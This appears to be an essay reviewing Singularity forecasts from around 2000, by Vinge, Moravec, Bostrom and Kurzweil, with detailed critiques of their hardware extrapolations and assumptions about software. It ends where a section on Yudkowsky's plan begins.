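# What transhumanists around 2000 expected before a technological Singularity, and how their forecasts fared

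## Who was forecasting a Singularity around 2000, and what they meant by it

A technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the change that would follow from it. For decades only a handful of scientists and novelists discussed the idea. Between about 1993 and 2005 a loose community formed around it, made up of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), science-fiction writers, roboticists and economists. They argued over when such an intelligence would appear and what people would have to build first. They produced dates, calculations and, in one case, a detailed plan of work. They also used the word "Singularity" for several different things, which makes their forecasts easy to misread.

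### The Extropians and their meeting places

Much of the argument took place among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement centred in California. Max More, an Oxford-educated philosopher, started it with his friend T. O. Morrow in 1988, when they published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. An email list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The magazine, which by then had several thousand subscribers, was merged into the website a year later. Most members were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and the movement's doctrine excluded socialists. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, found their ideas exciting and their politics callous.

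The Extropy Institute held five EXTRO conferences between 1994 and 2001, whose programmes are listed in its *Conferences & Summits*. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first, on "The Age of Robots". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the second keynote, and Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular machines, gave the third. The third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, already had a panel on the main dispute, called "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", with Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The 1999 conference focused on biotechnology and ageing, though the novelist Vernor Vinge also spoke. By June 2001 the Singularity was the main topic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote called "The Singularity Is Near", and a panel discussed how to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly.

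Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer who had joined the debate in his teens, spoke on that panel. He was a Singularitarian, someone who tries to bring about the Singularity as well as forecast it. According to Goertzel, discussions on Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian" email list led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in July 2000 to build such a machine. People around the institute also talked on a list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a technological idea is. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

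### From Good's argument to Vinge's essay

The word goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (quoted in Sandberg 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Ulam did not mention thinking machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced them in 1965, in a short argument that nearly everyone in the later debate either adopted or attacked.

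Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

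Good's premises are enough for one round of improvement. For an explosion, each new machine must also be able to make the next improvement, even if the easiest ones come first. Good's famous passage contains no argument for this, and Hanson and More both criticized this gap in 1998. Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but this does not refute his argument, which does not depend on the date.

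Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, combined the two strands. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." He made the full case ten years later in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The paper, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could "wake up", people could be linked to computers so closely that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge estimated from the hardware trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

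Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which is slow. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace humans by a similar margin. Sandberg later classed this argument as a restatement of Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge's own contribution was mostly a claim about foresight. He took the term "singularity" from physics and mathematics, where it marks the point at which a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

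### The exchange of 1998

By the late 1990s, thousands of conversations had touched on Vinge's idea, but few had discussed it at length. Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) to change that. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to each of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

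The result is the best single record of the debate, because people who disagreed were answering the same text in the same month. The thirteen were the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers More and Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Hanson and Yudkowsky, and the transhumanist writers Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. The record is lopsided, though. Good, Moravec, Drexler and Minsky were invited but sent nothing, and Kurzweil was not invited. Most of those who did write already took superhuman machines seriously. Vinge noticed that outsiders usually doubted anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas these critics mostly accepted that this was possible and doubted his claim that the machine's successors would be unknowable.

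In his reply, Vinge reduced the concept to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for a few more years, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Yudkowsky had written that the Singularity was both good and unavoidable. Vinge was drawn to this view, but he remarked that successful ideologies have often combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. His warning applies to much of what this circle wrote.

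On the list, the programmer Hal Finney discussed the favourite comparison of the time, that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. Finney (1998) pointed out that insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly that avoids all large animals, for example, has a crude but useful model of a human. People might likewise get some simple things right about superhuman minds. Hanson came to think that unknowability was a side issue and that the disagreement was about timing. Hanson wrote that almost anyone would grant that a billion years of further technology could produce something beyond present imagining, while Vinge thought the same change likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

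Hanson did not get the focused debate he wanted. When Vinge restated his two points and left the rest open, Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was a little unfair, because Vinge had separated his definition from his forecasts, as a careful critic would ask. But the forecasts were the interesting part, and Vinge defended them only by analogy and intuition. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible that quite accurately shows who believed what. In it, the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his trade: to the mathematician as a breakdown of models, to the nanotechnologist as control over matter, and to the economist as rapid growth at a knowable pace.

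Fifteen years later, More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted eight of the comments in an anthology as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Yudkowsky's is not among them.

### What the word could mean

Sandberg, who ran a much-used transhumanism website from Sweden, admitted in the Transhuman Page's entry *The Singularity* that the word had "no clear definition", and he distinguished three uses. In the *transcension*, humans become something more than human and beyond present understanding, for instance by moving their minds into computers. The *inflexion point* is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow, halfway up an S-shaped curve. World population had followed such a curve, with growth that accelerated for centuries and then slowed. The *prediction horizon* is the date beyond which people in the present cannot foresee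 events, as when a novelist cannot write a believable story set after a certain level of technology.

Bostrom's comment in the 1998 exchange cut the matter differently, into claims that could each be true or false. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast. Yudkowsky had illustrated it with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that human-equivalent computers take over the design of computers and need two years to double their own speed. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time, which is one year on the calendar, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

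2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so computing power would become infinite after four years. Yudkowsky told the list that this was an illustration of positive feedback and that he did not regard it as a realistic scenario. *Superintelligence* is the claim that somebody will create a mind well above the human level, such as Good's machine. *Unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards. Bostrom accepted that the first two might hold and doubted the third. He thought it fairly safe to predict, for example, that a superintelligence would spread outwards through space in a sphere, at a good fraction of the speed of light.

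Bostrom had the impression that Vinge believed all three, and asked what would follow if one was false. Vinge answered that he regarded verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

These definitions affect whether a predicted date counts as correct. Suppose that a machine surpasses the best human researchers in 2029. Vinge would have been right, because his window was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The same machine would not show that progress had turned vertical. More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", thought that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the companies and institutions around it. An inflexion point can be identified only in retrospect, once growth has slowed. A Singularity defined as a horizon has no date if Michael Lorrey was right. He objected on the list that "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future",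 because people who become more intelligent also see further ahead, so the horizon recedes as they approach it.

Later writers sorted the meanings again without settling on one. In an essay for the institute's blog, MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and noted that their strong forms contradict one another. For instance, one cannot predict the world of 2050 from a smooth curve and also hold that nobody can predict what happens after 2030. Sandberg counted nine meanings by 2009. Philosophers have since defined the idea more strictly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* adopts a definition under which a singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Few of the forecasts made around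 2000 would meet this definition, mainly because they left the quantity vague. People who work on AI alignment have largely dropped the word, according to AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity*.

### Speeds and routes

Forecasters used "takeoff" for the period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology advance much faster than before. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft one lasts years to a century. When Vinge gave the list his rough odds in September 1998, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, growing out of computing spread across vast numbers of small connected devices. His second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. He hoped he was wrong about the order, since a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer".

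They also disagreed about how to get there, and four technologies recur throughout.

A *seed AI* is a program that starts out less capable than a human and redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. In Yudkowsky's comment for the 1998 exchange, such a program sets off the last and fastest stage of the Singularity. More, in his comment, had no trouble believing in human-level AI but saw no reason why drastically superhuman AI should quickly follow. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves much smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection in the exchange, and reported in *Singularity Analysis* that trying to answer it had led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a document on how to design a seed AI.

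*Molecular nanotechnology* is Drexler's proposal for machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules one by one. It mattered to the debate partly because such machines could make computers far more powerful than any at the time. Bostrom thought nanotechnology and superintelligence would each lead fairly soon to the other, and left open which would come first.

*Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. Vinge liked that it avoided the usual arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, since the design would be copied from nature. But uploading alone would produce only what he called weak superhumanity, a human mind that runs faster. Hanson saw more potential in it, because owners of the hardware could copy a skilled upload as often as they liked.

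*Intelligence amplification* covers drugs, genetic changes, implants and close links between people and computers. Some Extropians were already trying it. Goertzel recalled that Chislenko took "smart drugs" that he believed gave him superhuman clarity. Chislenko also spent his career on software that recommended things to people based on other people's ratings, which he saw as a way for humans to pool their judgement. Vinge expected amplification to develop slowly, but thought it might "sneak up on us" from research that seemed unrelated.

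### Three views

Three main positions on what had to happen before a Singularity emerged from these materials. Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil held, with different degrees of confidence, that the date depended on computing power, and that intelligence would follow within years or at most a few decades once a machine could do as much raw calculation as a brain. Yudkowsky held that the real task was the software and that a small, determined group could do it early. He considered the order of inventions critical because he feared that nanotechnology would destroy civilisation if it arrived before a superintelligence that could control it. Hanson and More also expected great change, but thought it would spread through the economy at a pace set by investment, institutions and the increasing difficulty of further improvements.

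They disagreed about whether hardware or software was limiting progress, and about whether nanotechnology, brain scanning or enhanced humans had to come before a superhuman machine or would result from one. Yudkowsky thought a well-funded movement could change the date of the Singularity, whereas forecasts based on the price of computing gave such a movement little role. The forecasters' biggest disagreement was over whether the machines would transform research and the economy within weeks or over decades.

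## The view that computing power sets the date: Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all started from the same trend. Price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys, had grown exponentially for most of the twentieth century, through several complete changes of technology. If a human brain does a finite amount of computing, then anyone could extend the trend to estimate the year when a machine would match it. Moravec stated the view most plainly in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of his next book, where he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The four differed over how much computing a brain does, which machine to count, and how long the software would take.

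### Vinge's window

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) saw his four routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. Three depended directly on better computers. A thinking machine needs hardware on the scale of a brain, and a network that "wakes up" needs many fast, well-connected machines. People who work closely with computers become more capable as the computers improve, and Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. In his 2003 annotations to the essay, he added that the fourth route, improving the brain through biology, also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

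Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. He first put the event within the next thirty years, but the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates and wrote that he would be surprised if the event fell outside them. In 2003 he still considered the range reasonable.

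Vinge showed no calculation. He came closest in his account of a workshop that the Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants accepted an estimate Moravec had made in 1988, which put hardware equal to the brain ten to forty years from the workshop, between 2002 and 2032. That range almost exactly matches Vinge's own. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, so the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that in that case there might never be a Singularity. Engineers would fail to automate the design work that further improvements required, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s.

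Vinge thought it was "probably foolish" to expect a machine equal to a human before hardware matched the brain, unless its makers were content with one that thought very slowly. Even with such hardware, he expected the programming to be tricky and involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. In his view, computing power set the earliest plausible date, and his 25-year window left some room for delay.

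### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Turning the trend into a date required an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose job he could compare with a working program. The retina is the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, and it partly processes the image before sending anything to the brain. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec had spent decades writing programs that detected edges and movements for robots, so he knew roughly how much computing each detection took.

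His calculation has two steps. The retina handles about ten images per second, each with a million detections, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection:

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

(MIPS stands for "million instructions per second".) The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

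The first step is based on real programs that do a comparable job. The second is much weaker, because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would therefore have given 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate. He had scaled by neuron count in an earlier version of the estimate and got 10¹³ for the whole brain, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

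The figure also assumes very efficient software. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, and Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in that time. The programs would instead have to reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, and nobody had such programs for most of the brain.

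Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the near-even match as support. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a third or a thousandth would have been just as easy to believe. The second check compared memory with speed. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain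 holds 100 million megabytes, which fits the same ratio. This agreement is suggestive at best, since the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within about ten years. He did not think this would produce intelligent machines, because nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitating one person when a real person cost far less. Machines with human abilities would make economic sense when the computers running them cost about $1,000. At the pace of the time, that would happen in the 2020s, and he expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

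### The date formula and its sensitivity

All extrapolations of this kind use the same formula:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂(computing required ÷ computing now available)

Moravec reported that individual AI and robotics programs had about 500 MIPS to work with by 1998. They needed 100 million MIPS, which is 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings (log₂ 200,000). If computing power doubles every 18 months, that takes about 26 years, which puts the date at 2024.

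This group's best argument was that an error in the brain estimate makes surprisingly little difference to the date. If Moravec was wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date moves by only log₂(100), or 6.6, doublings, which take about ten years at 18 months each. The machine arrives in 2014 if the brain needs 10¹² instructions per second, and in 2034 if it needs 10¹⁶. A critic who thought Moravec's analogy with the retina hopelessly crude would still have to accept a date within their own lifetime or explain why the trend would stop.

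The forecast date is more sensitive to the other inputs. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, which had not been constant. Moravec put it at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. With the same 17.6 doublings, a 12-month pace gives 2016 and a two-year pace gives 2033. The date also depends on the price of the machine. A twenty-million-dollar computer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, a difference equivalent to about 21 years at 18 months per doubling. Very large errors in the formula's other inputs also move the date a long way. The workshop minority who feared a ten-billion-fold shortfall implied 33 doublings, or fifty years of uninterrupted growth.

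The formula worked only if that growth continued, and Moravec knew that many engineers expected it to end. He replied that they had said so in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across. Experienced engineers then published many warnings that heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of light would soon halt progress. Progress sped up instead, because laboratories already had solutions that nobody had needed until then. Moravec expected the warnings of 1996 to prove wrong too. His argument is reasonable for one more decade, a period for which he could point to prototype chips. For the 2020s, he was relying on devices that at the time worked mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

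### Bostrom's lower and upper bounds

Bostrom (1998) applied the same method more carefully in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He used the word "superintelligence" only for a single intellect that is far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to dealing with others. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than a person at many others. He then gave a lower and an upper estimate of the hardware required.

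For the lower bound he took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second. For the upper bound he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron and that no signal in the brain is redundant. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from the brain's background noise.

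Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. His lower bound of 10¹⁴ was about six doublings away, and he dated it to 2004 to 2008, depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months. He dated the upper bound to 2015 or 2024, and the formula reproduces both years if one uses the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. His dates for 10¹⁴ are far from Moravec's mainly because he used the best machine in the world, while Moravec used one that cost $1,000. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of that size for their own experiments.

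Bostrom was also more cautious about Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. He thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after roughly 2012. He therefore based his later dates on what was physically possible, and did not claim to know when people would build it.

Bostrom kept adding postscripts that show how the hardware forecast held up. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a real computer had passed the lower bound within the years he had named. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had begun to simulate neurons in far more detail than he had assumed. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,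 a hundred times his upper bound. In March 2008 he explained that he had meant only to outline a case for superintelligence in the first third of the century. Overall, he gave it less than a 50 percent chance by 2033.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil tried to explain the trend that Moravec and Bostrom had extrapolated, and he concluded that it would get steeper. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, and so speeds up exponentially. In his account, successful processes also attract more resources, which makes the rate of growth itself increase. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-shaped curve and eventually stops improving, but another method then replaces it and overall growth continues.

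Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census to the personal computer. It covers five successive technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The calculations per second that $1,000 bought had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. He gave the same figures to a wider public in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*.

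The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, at a rate k, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V:

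dW/dt = c₁c₂e^(kt)W, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil printed contains a mistake, since it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential.) The conclusion depends on the assumption that twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. Kurzweil called the model conservative, but he did not measure W. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the feedback is weaker, and the same equations give slower growth and possibly no acceleration.

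He obtained his dates from a curve fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that level around 2023 and 2 × 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains, around 2049. Elsewhere in the essay he expected supercomputers to match one brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by around 2020, and he described this as in line with his earlier predictions. His previous book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had come out in 1999. From 2000 onwards he also counted the calculations used by artificial neural networks, which he put at a hundredth of the normal cost or less. He estimated that this made the dates about six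 years earlier.

Kurzweil pointed out that even an error of several powers of ten in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years. Bostrom had similarly thought that a tenfold error would add three to five years to his upper bound. The shape of the curve matters much more. On Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. If it had stayed at its 2000 value, one brain for $1,000 would arrive around 2028 and ten billion brains around 2068. This hardly changes the first date but delays the second by almost twenty years.

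The essay circulated quickly. In February 2001 Molloy (2001) posted the whole of it to the Extropians list in case it disappeared from the web. Kurzweil expanded it into a book, and Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the Singularity a specific year. He now put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a program that reproduces its functions, and at 10¹⁹ for one that copies every detail of every neuron. In the early 2030s, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add

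10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

roughly the capacity of all human brains together. Kurzweil did not count this as the Singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. For that reason he set the date at 2045.

So 2045 is the year in which a ratio passes a billion, and Kurzweil didn't explain why he chose a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion. The date also requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow by a factor of a billion between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Nothing in the computing history he presented had improved even half that fast.

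| Forecast | Computing required (operations per second) | Machine counted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | best supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | best supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001, one brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2001, ten billion brains | 2 × 10²⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2049 |
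| Kurzweil, 2005, Singularity | 10³⁵ | one year's new computers | 2045 |

### Why the software was supposed to follow

Every date in the table except Kurzweil's 2045 is a date for hardware. Predicting when machines will be intelligent also requires assuming that somebody will write the software soon after the hardware exists. None of the four thought that fast computers would become intelligent by themselves. Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Each had a different reason for expecting the software to come.

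Moravec based this view on the history of AI. He attributed the field's lack of progress between 1960 and 1990 to weak computers, though most people took it as evidence that the problem was very hard. Throughout those years, he argued, AI researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system by his scale. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Laboratories that had used machines worth millions of dollars in the 1960s were using $10,000 workstations of similar speed by the mid-1980s. After 1990 the power available to individual projects began to double every year. Soon programs could read print and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

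Moravec reported that in robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated grey patch, as a guided missile does, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. At 1 MIPS, code that experts had tuned by hand worked best. At around 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than an "overburdened" programmer could. Text recognition likewise moved from hand-made descriptions of letter shapes to systems that learned everything from examples. The most far-sighted idea in Moravec's paper was that better hardware replaces part of the programmer's work, so the software problem shrinks as computers improve.

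The record shows that lack of computing power held AI back, but not that it was the only obstacle. Moravec could list the tasks computers had already mastered, but not those that would still be beyond them at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In one of his own examples, from 1996, a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does that much in a second and a half. With the right program, a machine could beat people at a hard intellectual task without coming close to the brain's computing power.

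Bostrom argued from biology that the brain probably uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that experience shapes most of its circuits. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and the region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex when they read Braille. If the cortex is this flexible, researchers need to discover only a general learning method and a rough initial layout, and the thousands of specialized circuits can develop from experience. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He did not expect much from backpropagation, a standard way of training artificial neural networks and now the basis of large AI models, because it worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

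Bostrom also noticed a circularity in the lower estimate. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ assumes compact programs that each replace a thousand neurons. If researchers can write such programs only after they have built and studied a complete artificial brain, the first artificial brain will need the larger machine, and the lower estimate will apply only to later ones. Bostrom mentioned this in a single sentence, but it greatly weakens the case for his 2004 date. He was more candid in a later paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which predicts that hardware will reach his upper estimate before 2019 and adds that the time needed for software is harder to analyse rigorously.

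Kurzweil proposed to copy the design from the brain. He expected scanners to improve exponentially, like other technologies, until around 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could map a living brain from inside its capillaries. He argued that there was less to copy than people feared, since the part of the human genome that specifies the brain's initial design came to only about 100 million bytes without its redundancy. He also described existing models of parts of the brain. A group at the University of Texas had simulated a small piece of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, with over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. The simulation learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye much as people and animals do, and when the researchers removed parts of it, it failed much as injured rabbits do. Lloyd Watts had modelled several stages of human hearing well enough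 to pick out one voice from background noise.

These models were real achievements, but they covered the parts of the brain that scientists understood best. The cerebellum repeats one simple wiring pattern billions of times. Kurzweil acknowledged that the cerebral cortex, which does most of what people call thinking, was the least understood region. Successes with the easiest regions are therefore weak evidence of how long the cortex will take to model.

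The forecasters' optimism about software is clearest in the time they allowed for it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, six years after the date he gave in 2001 for the hardware. Moravec allowed much longer. His article *Rise of the Robots* predicts that the first machines to rival human intelligence will appear in 2050, running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a speed he expected home computers to reach before 2030. The two men agreed fairly closely about when the hardware would arrive, but their dates for human-level AI were about twenty years apart.

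Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil expected superhuman machines to follow soon after the first human-level one. Bostrom argued that this would happen even if software stopped improving, because an AI moved to hardware twice as fast after 18 months would think twice as fast. It could also copy skills directly from other AIs, which people cannot do. In his 2003 notes, Vinge cited Moravec's book *Robot* for the slower alternative, a soft takeoff lasting decades or more.

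### Murphy's Counterpoint and the signs to watch for

Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than the others did. In his 1998 reply to critics, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no Singularity would happen. He thought the most likely explanation was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware (speed, bandwidth and memory).

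If E is the effectiveness of software and H the power of hardware, the rule is

E = k × log₂H

Each doubling of hardware then adds the same fixed amount, k, to what software can do, so a millionfold improvement in computers adds only twenty times k. Since hardware was doubling at regular intervals, software would improve at a steady rate, even with the exponential growth in hardware that Moravec and Kurzweil plotted. Computers would pass the power of the brain on schedule, but no dramatic change would follow.

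Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. Without a value for k, nobody can tell whether twenty steps would turn a word processor into a slightly better one or into an artificial scientist. He was thinking of large programming projects, which regularly collapsed under their own complexity. In this scenario, the Y2K problem, the fear that old programs would misread the year 2000, would be only the first famous case. By 2003 Vinge regarded the argument from software complexity as the strongest one against the Singularity, and he added the Counterpoint to his annotated essay.

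Vinge also wrote in 1998 that readers could judge which future they were in by how people built large systems. Spectacular software failures would not settle the question, he warned, because some would occur on the way to a Singularity too. If people went on treating software as engineering, with methods that specify exactly what a program will do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was probably coming, and the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later (about 2008 to 2013) might best be described in the language of animals. He thought people would trust such unpredictable systems with their lives, as they had trusted dogs, because at great size and complexity these systems would be more reliable than the alternative.

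The second sign was true, persistent technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, and that truly productive work would be done by an ever smaller elite. The third sign came from his reply to Sandberg, who had written about the scientists, engineers and business people on whom faster growth depends. If the Singularity was developing, the most effective research organizations would not suffer crippling shortages of such people. Vinge did not say why, but presumably machines would be doing more of the work. A research organization that is cutting back has no shortage of scientists either, so this sign counts as evidence only while research is growing.

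## The view that AI had to be built before nanotechnology: Yudkowsky's plan of 2000

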